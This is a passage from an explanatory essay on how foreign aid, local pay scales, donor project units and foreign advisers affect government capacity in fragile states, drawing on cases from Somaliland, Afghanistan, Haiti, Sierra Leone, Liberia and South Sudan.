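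How this affects the tax bargain depends on who receives the money. Water and farming projects that foreign agencies run themselves would change it least, because Somaliland has had such projects for decades. Trade could strengthen it, since more cargo at Berbera means more duty from more traders. Rent for a military base would be the most dangerous, because it would go straight to the government whether or not any Somalilander paid tax, and could give a president the money for soldiers that Tuur lacked in 1992.

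Even without recognition, foreign banks and donors had come to supply a quarter of Somaliland's budget. The cabinet approved the 2026 budget a month before Israel announced its recognition, so the 2027 budget is the first that could include new money from recognition.

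## Setting the pay of local staff hired by outside bodies

In most fragile states, unlike Somaliland in its early years, foreign agencies arrive in large numbers and need local accountants, interpreters, engineers and drivers. The pay they offer affects how many officials leave the government to work for them. In the hypothetical office of 100 officials, losing staff this way did more harm than giving up half the work.

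### How an agency arrives at a salary

Since 1949 the UN has set local pay by the Flemming principle, under which it offers the "best prevailing local conditions". *Economic Impact of Peacekeeping* (Carnahan, Durch and Gilmore, 2006) reports that in practice the UN matches whichever employer in the country offers the best terms. The study was done for the UN's peacekeeping department, using mission accounts and interviews in eight countries and territories. It argues that the rule made sense when the UN was opening offices in developed labour markets with many skilled workers. After a war there may be hardly any formal employers to compare, and the best payers are likely to be other foreign organisations. The UN's salary manual is more than 200 pages long with its annexes, but only a few paragraphs deal with such places.

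Other agencies then take the UN's figure as their starting point. Carnahan and colleagues found that donor governments' agencies generally paid slightly more than the UN, international charities less, and local charities less still. If the UN matches the best employer while donors pay slightly more than the UN, each can push the other's pay up. Suppose the UN pays an accountant $600 a month and a donor agency offers 10 percent more, or $660. At its next survey the UN matches the $660, so the donor raises its offer to $726, and after another round to about $799. The real procedure is slower and more elaborate, but every new agency with money but no staff adds another bidder. All the employers that Carnahan and colleagues studied had regular difficulty filling vacancies with qualified people, so much of the extra pay probably went on moving the same people from one office to another.

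The agencies have little reason to stop paying high wages, because local wages are a small part of their costs. Carnahan and colleagues calculated that raising local staff pay by half would add less than 1 percent to the budget of most UN missions. The same rise would add about 20 percent to many government budgets, and 30 or 40 percent to the costs of a local exporter who relies on cheap labour. Each agency gains a good accountant but bears almost none of the harm to the ministry that loses one. The economists Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman have modelled this problem, which the next section covers.

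Agencies also pay well because they want staff who turn up, stay and handle money honestly. Economists call pay above the going rate for this purpose an efficiency wage. But managers may also overpay because they do not know the going rate. DeMattee and Rutherford (2021), in *Biases in low-information environments*, collected 843 salaries from 77 private employers in Haiti in 2011, the year after its earthquake. The average salary was about $14,000. After allowing for the job and the qualifications it required, they found that international charities paid about $7,000 a year more than other private employers. The gap shrank to less than $1,000, too small to distinguish from chance, once they also allowed for what the same job paid in the employer's home country and whether the employer had joined a consultancy's salary survey. Employers in the survey paid about $12,000 more than the others.

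DeMattee and Rutherford conclude that managers hold on to whatever figures they have. But only six of the 77 employers had joined the survey, and five of those were international charities. Joining may just be a mark of the richest charities, which is close to the explanation DeMattee and Rutherford suggest for the size of the effect. They had no data on government salaries, so they could not measure the pay gap between charities and the state.

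### What peacekeeping missions paid

Carnahan and colleagues did compare the UN with governments. They set the monthly pay of a mid-level UN administrator beside that of a civil servant with similar responsibilities:

| Place | UN mission | Government | UN pay as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste (2001) | $210 | $123 | 1.7 |
| Haiti | $626 | $238 | 2.6 |
| Kosovo (2004) | €790 | €145 | 5.4 |
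| Sierra Leone | $363 | $30–50 | 7–12 |
| Burundi | $558 | $40 | 14 |
| Liberia | $578 | $25 | 23 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo (2005) | $763 | $25 | 31 |

The summary puts the pay gap between local staff of outside bodies and government employees at two to ten times, which is too low for at least three of these places. In Congo, the UN administrator earned ten times as much as the most senior official in the agriculture department. The UN also paid on time and often provided health care.

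In Timor-Leste and Kosovo, the UN was both the government and an employer, so it had to choose between government wages the state could not easily afford and wages too low to keep staff. Timor-Leste's new civil service pay scale rose partly to compete with the mission's. The lowest civil service wage, $85 a month, in effect became the national minimum, compared with a minimum of about $40 in a neighbouring Indonesian province. In Kosovo, foreign officials in the fiscal authority held government pay near the level of neighbouring countries, and government staff then earned a fraction of what Kosovars working alongside them in the mission were paid for similar jobs.

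Morten Bøås and Kathleen Jennings use the term "peacekeeping economy" for activity that would not exist, or would exist only on a much smaller scale and at lower pay, without the foreigners (NUPI, *Defining the Peacekeeping Economy*). Carnahan and colleagues judged that this economy does more good than its critics believe. Outside Kosovo, less than a tenth of mission spending reached local people, but in four very poor places even that raised national income by 4 to 8 percent. They found no widespread inflation. The largest harm named in their interviews was the effect on wages and hiring, and private employers complained too. A participant in the fieldwork, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2006), described local businessmen who were angry that a mission's high daily wages had led their own workers to press them for more pay.

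Carnahan and colleagues state that no quantitative study had counted the officials who left their ministries for the missions, although they heard stories of such moves in most places they visited. In Sierra Leone, people told them that everyone at the UN radio station had previously worked for the government station. Even small losses can matter: the mission in Burundi planned for only 423 local staff, but Carnahan and colleagues argue that fewer than a hundred able people may be enough to push reform through a weak bureaucracy. Their drivers on these visits were regularly university graduates, so the missions also failed to use some of the talent that the ministries lost.

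The pay gap is well documented, but the ministries' loss of staff is not. Measuring that loss well would require a ministry's staff records from before and after the agencies arrived, including each person's qualifications and next job. Few governments just out of a war could produce such records, and in Afghanistan the government did not even know which of its employees the donors were paying.

### Pay in Kabul in July 2010

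The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, known as SIGAR, audited American spending there. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Mitigate Inconsistencies in and Lack of Safeguards over U.S. Salary Support* (2010) compares monthly pay scales for Afghans who worked for the government or advised it:

| Scale | Monthly pay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary civil service | $100–650 |
| Government scale for senior and specialist staff | $400–1,500 |
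| Advisers whom the UN Development Programme (UNDP) hired itself | $438–2,518 |
| US embassy's public affairs section | $350–5,000 |
| Advisers whom the government hired with UNDP money | $832–6,500 |
| Managers on a World Bank programme | $800–7,572 |

The lowest-paid adviser the government hired with UNDP money earned more than the highest-paid official on the ordinary scale, and the highest-paid adviser earned ten times as much as that official. An Afghan accountant could also earn much more by moving between donors. The top of the World Bank scale was about $5,000 a month higher than the top of the scale for UNDP's own hires.

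Donors also paid salary supplements to people who stayed in their government jobs. In the president's office, officials with a government salary of $200 a received between $1,500 and $4,300 more. SIGAR put the largest supplements at about 20 times base pay. The amounts followed no common rule. One government spokesman received $4,600 in supplements, while a spokesman in another ministry received $1,800.

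### An average of $564 a month

In January 2010 President Hamid Karzai ordered a count of everyone in the government whom donors were paying. The next month the finance ministry arrived at 6,647 people and $45 million a year, which gives an average of

$45,000,000 ÷ 6,647 ÷ 12 ≈ $564 a month.

The average of $564 a month is less than the top of the ordinary civil service scale, but it gives almost no information about the few hundred highest-paid staff, who are the ones the drain argument concerns. Nine drivers on $200 and one adviser on $3,840 would have the same average. The real list also mixed low-paid and high-paid staff. Of 900 people whom American agencies were paying, 265 were gardeners, cooks, cleaners, drivers, guards and dormitory staff. By the finance ministry's figures, the World Bank paid its 1,656 people an average of about $930 a month, while the 1,602 people on UNESCO's list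 cannot have averaged more than about $400.

The count was also too low because some donors did not reply and others gave incomplete answers. UNDP omitted the almost 1,000 advisers it had lent to government offices, two-thirds of its total. Many donors listed advisers but not supplements, partly because nobody had defined either term for them. The finance ministry recorded 856 people paid with American money, at a cost of $7.9 million a year, but the embassy's list from the same month came to over $12 million a year. SIGAR does not explain the difference. When USAID, the US aid agency, tried to list its own recipients in 2008, it needed almost a year.

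### Two pay gaps in Haiti

Foreign agencies also pay their foreign staff much more than their local staff. In *The internal brain drain*, Lemay-Hébert, Marcelin and colleagues (2020) use material they gathered in Haiti to describe internal brain drain as an equilibrium between two tensions. One is between what the state pays and what international bodies pay their Haitian staff, and the other is between those bodies' separate pay scales for Haitians and foreigners. They argue that both tensions contribute to emigration, and that any policy that eases one will affect the other.

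When an outside body raises the pay of its local staff, it narrows the gap between them and its foreign staff but widens the gap between them and public employees. Cutting their pay does the reverse. Suppose a nurse in a Haitian public hospital earns $300 a month, a Haitian nurse at a foreign charity earns $900, and a foreign nurse there earns $3,600. The charity's Haitian nurse earns three times the public wage and a quarter of the foreign one. If the charity doubles her pay to $1,800, the foreign nurse earns only twice as much as she does, but she earns six times the public wage. If the charity halves her pay to $450, the public hospital can almost compete, but the foreign nurse earns eight times as much as she does. Whatever the charity pays her, the two ratios multiply to twelve, the ratio of the foreign wage to the public one. Reducing the overall unfairness therefore requires raising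 public wages or cutting foreign ones.

Both gaps could lead people to emigrate. A nurse who stays in the public hospital is poor, while one who works for a charity learns languages, makes contacts abroad and sees daily what a foreign passport is worth. But the study does not measure how many people left for these reasons. DeMattee and Rutherford note that Lemay-Hébert and colleagues themselves complained that poor data and closed salary surveys hindered a rigorous analysis.

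Evidence from elsewhere supports one step in the argument. Mungcal (2011), in *New Global Task Force Aims to Promote Equal Salaries for Local, Foreign Aid Workers*, reports a British-funded study in which foreign aid workers earned on average four times as much as local colleagues in similar jobs. Local staff felt a keen sense of injustice, which the researchers linked, along with low motivation and job satisfaction, to a stronger wish to work abroad. However, many people who want to emigrate never do.

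### Would they have emigrated anyway?

Defenders of high local pay reply that the ministry would have lost these people anyway. A surgeon who can't live on a public salary will go to Montreal if no charity in Port-au-Prince hires her, and one already in Montreal won't come back for $300 a month. In the staff formula, agencies raise p, the share of staff they hire away, but may lower q, the share who leave for other reasons.

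War and unpaid wages drive skilled people out before the agencies arrive. SIGAR cites a 2002 assessment of Afghanistan, made as the aid effort was starting, which found that many senior officials had already left the country or looked for part-time work elsewhere. Hiring locally also saves money. Carnahan and colleagues estimate that a foreign employee costs ten to fifty times as much as a local one.

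A surgeon who stays in the country does not necessarily return to the public hospital. A small study of people who had left the UN mission in Kosovo found that the overwhelming majority of those with new jobs were working for another international agency. Carnahan and colleagues found little if any evidence of former mission staff moving into public service. They report that in Cambodia, more than a decade after the UN mission closed, aid agencies were still among the most attractive employers, and universities ran development studies courses to supply them with staff.

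Outside help can also drive away people it never hires. *Aide internationale et développement en Haïti* (Lemay-Hébert and Pallage 2012) describes Haitian doctors who lost their patients to free foreign clinics and left the country. Higher pay at the clinics would have helped only the doctors the clinics hired.

A better study is possible because the missions in Congo and Kosovo required all applicants to pass a basic skills test. Researchers could compare people who narrowly passed with people who narrowly failed, who should be similar in most other ways, and see who was abroad and who was in a ministry five years later. Without such a comparison, the reply is plausible but unproven. It is more plausible for doctors and engineers whom foreign employers want. It is much weaker for a provincial payroll clerk who speaks no foreign language and has nowhere else to go.

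### Remedies

A harmonised scale, under which all donors pay local staff the same rates, would stop donors bidding against each other. In July 2010 the donors and the Afghan government agreed to seek an understanding on one within six months. Igoe (2016), in *Should donors pay locally hired staff less to avoid government 'brain drain'?*, reports that six years later donors were still discussing it and said the talks were at an early stage, although the government had commissioned a study with a proposal in 2013. Contractors objected that lower pay would make it harder to hire qualified people and would set a bad precedent for other countries. The US embassy had also told SIGAR that the ambassador could not control what other donors paid. This is a problem because a donor that keeps to the scale loses its staff if others ignore it.

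Angola and Mozambique harmonised health workers' pay, according to research that DeMattee and Rutherford summarise. DeMattee and Rutherford do not report whether fewer health workers left as a result.

A donor can cap its own pay without waiting for other donors. Under a USAID rule from 1988, salary supplements could not exceed what the host government could be expected to pay itself within a reasonable time, and ministers and other policymakers could not receive them at all. In 2008 USAID discovered that it was breaking this rule in Afghanistan, and successive heads of the agency waived it twice so that payments to the president's office could continue. UNDP tried to lower its pay by giving the Afghan government money to hire advisers itself, but SIGAR found that the top salary on the new scale was almost $4,000 a month higher than on the old one. Caps seem to fail because agencies urgently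 need particular people, which is also why they overpay.

No-poaching rules restrict who can be hired, whatever the pay. The World Bank had a policy in Afghanistan of not recruiting people who held government posts, but many of them applied anyway. An official can get round such a rule by resigning first, so Mukherjee and Manning (2002), in the World Bank note *Salary Top-ups*, propose a cooling-off period between leaving the government and taking a donor's contract. South Africa's government made agreements with health programmes not to poach its staff, but DeMattee and Rutherford give no results for these. Such rules also place the whole burden on the official, who must stay in a job that may not pay enough to support her family, so they are easier to defend when the ministry pays on time.

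Missions can also buy services from local firms instead of hiring people directly. Carnahan and colleagues favour this because contractors generally pay close to local rates. It suits cleaning and security, but few ministry accountants leave for that kind of work, so it does little to keep skilled staff in government.

Tying supplements to posts that the state has agreed to fund is the most promising remedy, because it prepares for the donor's departure. When USAID moved its payments for the president's office into the finance ministry, it required each post to be on the government's official staff list, excluded ministers, and asked for a plan to transfer the cost. The number of supplements fell from more than 200 requested to 57. At the education ministry, where there was no such condition, USAID had paid more than 490 people, none of them in posts on the staff list. When the money stopped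 in December 2009, the civil service commission refused to add the posts, in part because the salaries were too high, and all the recipients lost their jobs. Deloitte, the contractor, expected the ministry to lose most of the capacity it had gained, although a good number of the 490 had been cooks, guards and drivers.

Requiring the state to agree to fund a post helps only if donors check that it has agreed and the state can pay. In March 2010 USAID announced that it would fund only posts on the staff list, but a month later SIGAR found that USAID had not asked for the list for the president's office. Donors were also paying for an estimated 82 percent of Afghan government spending, so they would still be the main funders of posts that the state had agreed to fund, through the government's budget.

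## Running projects through the government or around it

Donors in Afghanistan could pay an adviser through the finance ministry or directly, and donors face the same choice with whole projects. A project can go through the recipient government's budget, treasury, procurement and audit procedures, which aid officials call country systems. Or the donor can create a project implementation unit, an office that runs one donor project, often outside the normal ministry structure.

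### One road project, two routes

Suppose a donor offers a country $10 million to repair rural roads over four years. If the money goes through the government, the finance ministry enters it in the budget and parliament votes on it. The works ministry's engineers choose the roads and write the tender. Contractors send their bills to the ministry, a district engineer inspects the repairs, and the treasury pays. The process is slow, and some steps go wrong. The tender may come too late for work in the dry season, or the treasury may delay a payment because it needs the cash for wages.

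If the donor sets up a separate unit, it opens an account at a commercial bank, rents an office and hires a director, two engineers, an accountant and a procurement officer, quite possibly from the works ministry and at several times their old pay. The unit follows the donor's tender rules, reports to the donor every quarter and pays an international firm to audit its books. It may well finish the roads sooner. The ministry's officials get much less practice:

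| Task | What officials do if the money goes through the government | What they do if a separate unit runs the project |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing roads | Rank the districts and defend the list in parliament | Comment on the unit's list |
| Hiring contractors | Write the tender and deal with complaints | Nothing |
| Paying contractors | Match bills to inspections and plan the treasury's cash | Nothing |
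| Auditing | Follow the money through the government's books | Perhaps read a summary |
| Maintaining the roads | Use their own contracts, maps and budget line | Start without records or a budget |

The unit's staff, most of whom are probably nationals, learn a good deal. But the ministry gains from this only if they return to it, and their next job may be in another donor's unit.

The finance ministry also suffers because it cannot plan for roads it does not know about. According to the OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011), the budgets of 78 countries recorded only 41 percent of the aid meant for their government sectors in 2010. Donors often report their plans too late. Some governments also leave money out deliberately. Rwanda's budget law excludes funds that ministries do not control, and Cambodia omits technical cooperation that donors fund with grants.

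### Units inside ministries and trust funds

Many projects run partly through the government and partly around it. A donor might let the treasury pay the contractors but insist on its own tender rules, or use the government's accounting system but send in its own auditor.

Putting a project unit inside the ministry's building changes little by itself. If the unit's director answers to the donor and its staff have project contracts, the ministry provides only office space. The ministry keeps the staff and files after the project ends if its own head of roads runs the unit with ministry engineers, even if the donor's rules governed every tender. The OECD reports that some countries made existing units accountable to the government, and that others set up government-led units with a common set of procedures.

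In a trust fund that pays through the budget, several donors pool their money under one manager, often the World Bank. The government pays its teachers or contractors from its own treasury, outside accountants check the receipts, and the fund reimburses the spending that passes. The Afghanistan Reconstruction Trust Fund, which began in 2002, helped pay government wages and running costs this way. Officials handle the spending themselves and learn from rejected receipts what they did wrong, but the government needs enough cash to pay first.

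Pooling funds seems to make donors more willing to use country systems. In a set of countries where donors supported education plans, only 29 percent of education aid used the government's financial management systems. In Lesotho, Nepal and Zambia, which had pooled funds, the share was over 95 percent. Donors may have chosen to pool their money where they already trusted the government, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

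### The Paris target

In 2005 donors and recipient governments signed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, which set targets for 2010. One was to cut the number of parallel units, those outside the country's own institutions, by two-thirds. The OECD tracked the number in 32 countries:

| Year | Parallel units |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,696 |
| 2007 | 1,525 |
| 2010 | 1,158 |
| Target for 2010 | 565 |

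Donors therefore closed or converted a net 538 units, but the target required 1,131. An earlier progress sheet, *Paris declaration on aid effectiveness*, gives 1,817 units for 2005 and a target of 611. The two baselines probably differ because the final count included only countries that took part in both the first and last surveys.

The number of donor project units is a poor measure of how much work went back to ministries. When two donors merge their units, the number falls by one, even if the new unit is larger than the old ones combined. It falls by the same amount whether a unit closes because its road is finished or because its staff joined the ministry.

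Survey respondents often attributed the shortfall to donors' lack of confidence in local systems. Headquarters rules were another obstacle, and some donors, particularly those with no office in the country, would not fund a project without a unit. Governments wanted units too, and some told the OECD that units paid out money more efficiently and managed risk better. A minister may also like having an office with vehicles, good salaries and a budget that parliament does not see.

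The OECD found at best a weak relationship between the quality of a country's financial management and donors' use of its systems. Donors put a larger share of their aid through Nepal's systems than through Burkina Faso's, although Nepal scored 2.5 on the World Bank's scale and Burkina Faso 4.5. Afghanistan's score rose between 2007 and 2010, while the share of aid using its systems almost halved. This weakens the case for the usual advice to ministries, which is to improve their accounts so that donors will put more aid through government systems.

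### Theft, speed and proof

Donors go around a government for three main reasons. They fear that officials will steal or waste the money, they want results quickly, and they have to show their own taxpayers what the money bought. A bridge built by the donor's own unit is much easier to show taxpayers than a 2 percent share of a works ministry's budget.

In *Bypass or Engage* (2013), the political scientist Simone Dietrich tested whether fear of theft and waste leads donors to avoid working through governments. She argues that donors would rather work with governments, partly because this helps diplomatic relations, but turn to charities, UN agencies and contractors when a government seems likely to lose the money. Those organisations depend on donors for their next contract, so a donor can punish bad work by hiring someone else.

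One study compared the share of aid that bypassed each government with a rating of that government's quality from 0 to 5, using records of how 22 donor countries delivered their aid from 2005 to 2009. It controlled for other influences, including war, natural disasters, trade and distance. At a rating of about 1, typical of Sudan, Chad and Haiti, the study's model predicts that a donor will send more than 90 percent of its aid around the government. The predicted share falls to about 45 percent at 2.5, which is near the average, and to under 20 percent at 3.5, the level of Chile.

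The pattern held when she left out the weakest states, where donors may have had no functioning government to work through. It did not hold for France, Portugal, Austria or Greece when she examined each donor separately. *Corrupt Governments Receive Less Bilateral Aid* (Acht, Omar Mahmoud and Thiele, 2014) also found that donors use charities and international organisations to bypass badly governed states.

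Dietrich and the OECD studied different decisions, which is why their results seem to conflict. Dietrich counts aid as going to the government whenever the government is a partner in the project, even if the donor keeps the money in its own account. The OECD examined whose accounts, auditors and tenders were used for aid to the government sector. Donors seem to consider a government's quality when deciding whether to work with it at all, but much less when deciding whose systems to use.

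Her study explains what donors do but leaves open whether bypassing a government reduces theft or helps the poor. She notes that local charities can also be corrupt or badly organised, and she expects only that less money will go astray. Like Fukuyama, she warns that bypass can hamper the building of a state, calling it a "double-edged sword". For this reason, the US government announced in 2010 that it would work more through Haiti's government. It has also recently turned towards government-to-government agreements in health aid.

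The argument from speed is strongest when people need the service at once and the project unit will close soon. It is weaker for a ten-year roads programme, because a unit that saves six months on each contract also deprives the ministry of ten years of practice. The argument from proof comes from donors' own politics, since they need to show voters what their aid achieved. A donor could meet much of that need by publishing the government's audit reports, if voters at home would accept a share in a national result.

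### Ten donors and one civil service

One project unit with five staff does little harm to a ministry, but a ministry may have to deal with dozens of them. *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients* (Knack and Rahman, 2007) models a donor deciding how many government administrators to hire for its own projects. Losing these administrators harms every project that relies on the civil service, including those of other donors.

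A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that hiring a ministry accountant is worth B to the donor's project and does harm C, spread over all the projects in the country. The donor runs a share s of those projects. It cares about the others a fraction a as much as about its own, which is what Knack and Rahman mean by altruism. The donor hires the accountant if

B > C × [s + a(1 − s)]

Suppose that hiring away an accountant gains a donor $30,000 (B) and does $100,000 of harm (C) across all projects. A donor that has a tenth of the projects and no concern for the rest counts only $10,000 of the harm, so it hires. If ten such donors each hire one accountant, they gain $300,000 in total and do $1 million of harm. A donor with half the projects counts $50,000 of the harm and does not hire. A donor with a tenth of the projects also does not hire if it cares a quarter as much about other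 projects as about its own, because it then counts 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.325 of the harm, or $32,500.

Knack and Rahman then compared countries, using an index of bureaucratic quality from 1982 to 2001. Bureaucratic quality tended to decline where many donors each had a small share of the aid, as the model implies, but the index cannot show that hiring caused the decline. Many small donors also bring more meetings, reports and visiting delegations, which could wear down a ministry even if it lost no staff. A no-poaching rule would help with hiring, but only fewer or larger projects would reduce the paperwork.

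### Whether aid weakens institutions

Other economists have asked whether aid as a whole harms the institutions of the countries that receive it. Bräutigam and Knack (2004), in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that countries receiving more aid tended to see larger declines in the quality of governance and to collect less tax as a share of GDP. Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle (2006) reviewed the research and argued that large amounts of aid over many years can make a government answer to donors more than to its own taxpayers. Eubank makes the converse argument about Somaliland, that its government had to answer to taxpayers because it received little aid.

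Sam Jones and Finn Tarp reached a different conclusion in 2016. Using more detailed aid data and several measures of political institutions, they found that aid had a small positive effect overall, which came mostly from steady aid intended to improve governance. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because Jones and Tarp studied political institutions, while Bräutigam and Knack were also concerned with administration and tax. For example, a country's elections could improve while its treasury got worse.

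Cause and effect are hard to separate because aid, like UN missions, often goes where states are weak. By Dietrich's figures, Haiti received about $70 of aid per person in 2008 and Tanzania about $47. This difference does not show that aid damaged Haiti's government, which was weak long before 2008. Wars cause a similar problem because they wreck ministries and bring in emergency money at about the same time.

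Total aid is also a poor measure of what officials experience. More than 60 percent of Haiti's aid bypassed its government, compared with 15 percent of Tanzania's. Most cross-country studies combine money that officials managed with money that bypassed them, although the two should have different effects if the drain argument is right.

A better test needs something that raises aid for reasons unrelated to how well a country is governed. Temporary membership of the UN Security Council is one possibility, since Dietrich cites research showing that donors use aid to buy temporary members' votes. But a temporary seat lasts only two years, and institutions usually take much longer to change.

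Research on aid for a single function is more useful for designing projects. The OECD cites an evaluation of donor support for public financial management, which found that countries receiving more technical assistance had better systems. The link was weak, with an additional $40 million to $50 million a year associated with a rise of half a point in the average score. Donors may also have chosen governments that were already reforming. Longer support was associated with better laws and procedures and stronger work in central offices, but these could be either real progress or changes in form that do not improve how the systems function.

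### Absorbing the units in Sierra Leone and Liberia

A separate unit does much less lasting damage if the ministry later takes over its people, files and work. Sierra Leone and Liberia came out of civil wars in the early 2000s with ministries that could do very little, and donors brought in a lot of outside help.

In 2009 a team from the World Bank and the UN Development Programme visited both countries to see whether such help was building capacity. Morgan (2011) draws on those visits in *International Support for Capacity Development in Post-Conflict States*. He found that the need for quick action often made capacity a secondary concern, and that programmes chronically underestimated how long the work would take. Plans for building capacity also tended to leave out its cost, although neither government had enough money to cover running costs, and a ministry cannot absorb a unit whose staff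 it cannot pay.

The wage bill left little room for new staff. Blum and Rogger report that in four of five post-conflict states, a group that included Sierra Leone and Liberia, wages took at least half of government spending a decade after the war. To hire five project engineers, a minister might have to dismiss people whose jobs had helped keep the peace.

Hiring rules were another obstacle. Liberian ministries bypassed their own Civil Service Agency by paying temporary staff out of general allowance funds, so a unit's staff could join a ministry in practice without ever getting a permanent post. One official explained that "the institutions have to function" and could not wait for the agency's procedures. Donors gave the same reason for bypassing the ministries.

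Both countries returned most health care to public servants, but it is much less clear that they did the same with the work of the project units. The state already recognised nurses as its own kind of employee, and politicians gained from opening clinics. Procurement officers in the project units had neither advantage, and their skills were worth more to the next donor than to the ministry.

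## Foreign advisers: training civil servants or doing their work

Many foreign specialists work inside ministries, not in separate project units. Under the counterpart model, such an adviser prepares a local official to take over. Grevstad and Hauglin judged the model's first generation a failure, but donors still use it, now often calling it mentoring or twinning. The adviser can go home once the official no longer needs her, but she often ends up doing the official's work without anyone having decided that she should.

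### How the adviser comes to write the paper

Suppose a finance ministry has to present its spending plans at a donor conference on Friday. On Monday a foreign adviser sends an outline to her counterpart, a civil servant in the ministry. He earns too little to support his family and drives a taxi in the afternoons, so by Wednesday he has written half a page. On Thursday night the adviser writes the paper herself. The minister likes it, and the adviser's quarterly report lists one policy paper delivered. Next time, the minister asks the adviser directly. The counterpart then has less to do and learns less, which gives the minister more reason to keep going to the adviser.

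Sometimes an adviser's counterpart does little work or is absent. Felix da Costa, Haldrup and colleagues (2013), in *Friends in need are friends indeed*, found capable and committed civil servants in South Sudan, but also "corridor sitters", who drew a salary but did very little and sometimes did not come to work.

Advisers' contracts give them further reasons to do civil servants' work instead of training them. *Capacity development at the national level in fragile and conflict-affected states* (Lucas, 2014) reviews research showing that donors typically hire advisers for their technical knowledge, judge them by their technical output and give them little time to share what they know. According to *Value-for-Money?*, a working paper from the peacebuilding organisation Interpeace, high salaries also push advisers to do a job quickly themselves. The paper adds that some may deliberately avoid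 training a successor to keep their posts, but does not estimate how many.

Short postings also discourage advisers from teaching. Suppose a ministry needs one paper a month, and an adviser can write it alone in 5 days. If she teaches her counterpart to write it, the first six papers take her 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 days, and each later paper takes her one day to check. Teaching therefore saves her time only if she stays longer than nine months.

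| Papers so far | Her days if she writes them | Her days if she teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 42 |
| 9 | 45 | 45 |
| 21 | 105 | 57 |

An adviser on a one-year contract who spends three months learning how the ministry works has time for nine papers, so teaching saves her no time. If she stays two years, she has time for 21 papers and saves 48 days. But if the counterpart leaves for a better-paid job after six papers, she has lost 12 days and must start again with somebody else. The ministry gains from teaching even in the one-year case, because it ends up with an official who can write the paper. The adviser gets no credit for that if she is judged only on the papers produced under her contract.

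Advisers also end up doing more of the work when the working language is foreign to local officials. Interpeace notes that these officials may not be able to read the reports that advisers write. In South Sudan, several advisers recalled writing speeches for ministers and the president on subjects outside their jobs, because the leaders valued the advisers' native English.

A government office can perform better even if its civil servants learn little. After its war, Liberia's government brought professionals home from abroad, and the offices they joined performed better. Yet an evaluation found that they passed on very little knowledge to the civil servants around them, as Petersen and Engberg-Pedersen (2013) report in *Capacity Development of Central State Institutions in Fragile Situations*.

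### What 900 officials said

In 2019 and 2020 researchers at the Center for Global Development surveyed more than 900 civil servants responsible for planning, budgeting and monitoring in 40 public bodies in the Central African Republic, Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria. Nearly half thought their own organisations could do much of the work of consultants and seconded staff, and only one in ten thought their organisations could do none of it.

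The Center reports these answers by country, not by task, so they do not show which work the officials had in mind. Its figures on how often units relied on outside experts are more specific. In Ethiopia, one unit in three used them always or most of the time for reforms, such as redesigning a system, and about one in four did so for routine assignments. In Nigeria, around 15 percent relied on them that often. Counterparts should take over routine work soonest, because it comes up often enough for them to practise.

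More than half of respondents in Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria thought that their own staff could do most of the experts' work, compared with less than 9 percent in the Central African Republic. The Center takes this as a sign that outside experts may be indispensable in fragile states. That may be right, but officials who have never done a task are poorly placed to judge whether they could do it. The Center also warns that some respondents may not know what consultants do or may be protecting their own positions, and that skilled staff may lack the time.

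### Forty advisers in South Sudan's finance ministry

South Sudan governed itself from 2005, after decades of war with the government in Khartoum, and became independent in 2011. Few of its first leaders had ever worked in a government. In 2004, as rebels, they managed about $120,000 in revenue. By 2006 their government had $1.7 billion, mostly from oil. Donors sent advisers to most ministries.

*South Sudan's Capability Trap* (Larson, Ajak and Pritchett, 2013) describes a country that keeps receiving help and adopting reforms but hardly gets better at carrying anything out. The paper draws on interviews with more than forty officials, donors and consultants in the capital, Juba. The finance ministry alone had over forty advisers, who worked for several contractors and donors and had overlapping tasks. Most of the advisers interviewed regretted that their job was to do the work rather than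 pass on skills.

One donor official said "We're talking to ourselves!" about an exchange of letters between the justice minister and the finance minister. A consultant drafted the justice minister's letter, a consultant in the finance ministry drafted the reply, and the first consultant answered it.

Larson and colleagues rate most of these advisers high on responsibility for results and low on responsibility for the client's growth, the two scales of a grid that consultants use. This was partly deliberate. In 2009 USAID counted only 150 foreigners supporting the civil service and wanted many more, since other countries rebuilding after war had had 3,000 to 5,000. It wanted the government's functions working as soon as possible, whoever performed them. That is a defensible aim for a new state, but donors presented this substitution as capacity building.

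Donors held many workshops. The South Sudanese government reviewed all training from 2005 to 2009 that had involved travel. An official who worked on the review said that staff who had gone to learn about writing reports and strategic plans produced no more of either when they came back. USAID listed 2,004 trained staff of the executive branch among its results for 2011.

Better teaching might not have helped much where the lesson was irrelevant to how the ministry worked. A donor official said advisers helped prepare the budget, and then army generals came to the minister's office and made the real allocations. A clerk who learned budgeting from an adviser was learning a procedure that the ministry kept mainly for show.

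This evidence comes from interviews, and Pritchett helped to devise the theory that the paper applies. South Sudan was also an extreme case, where about half of the civil servants had only primary schooling. Two months after the paper appeared, the country's leaders went to war with each other. In *South Sudan's December 2013 conflict*, Gerenge blames state-building that dealt only with formal institutions, along with claims of ethnic supremacy on both sides. Better teaching by advisers would probably not have prevented the war.

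### Mentors from Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda

South Sudan also tried the counterpart model with civil servants from neighbouring countries. Between 2011 and 2013, Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda sent 199 officers for two-year terms. Their governments kept paying their salaries, Norway paid their allowances and travel, and the UN Development Programme helped manage the scheme. Each officer was supposed to coach a South Sudanese "twin", but 17 percent ended up without one.

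Early reviews were favourable. Among the twins, 95 percent agreed that they were learning a lot, and 82 percent of the officers thought that their institutions' services had improved. Petersen and Engberg-Pedersen, drawing on independent fieldwork, report real gains in basic office skills, such as drafting and filing, but say that little had changed for the public. The government had too little money to pay for inspections or to carry out the policies that the pairs had drafted. The Global Observatory's *Neighboring Africans Assist South Sudan With the Pains of Statebuilding* (2013) quotes the undersecretary for public service, whose ministry was running the scheme, as saying that it had helped "to a large extent" with the lack of skills.

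A second phase sent another 90 officers in 2015, mainly to work outside the capital. Chiwara and Geoffrey (2020), in *End-line Evaluation for the Support to Public Administration Project*, visited six places after the phase ended. The project had produced 53 strategic plans and frameworks against a target of five. But in Rumbek the officers had left before finishing the state's development plan. It was still unfinished in February 2020, and the civil servants paired with the officers said they could not complete it alone.

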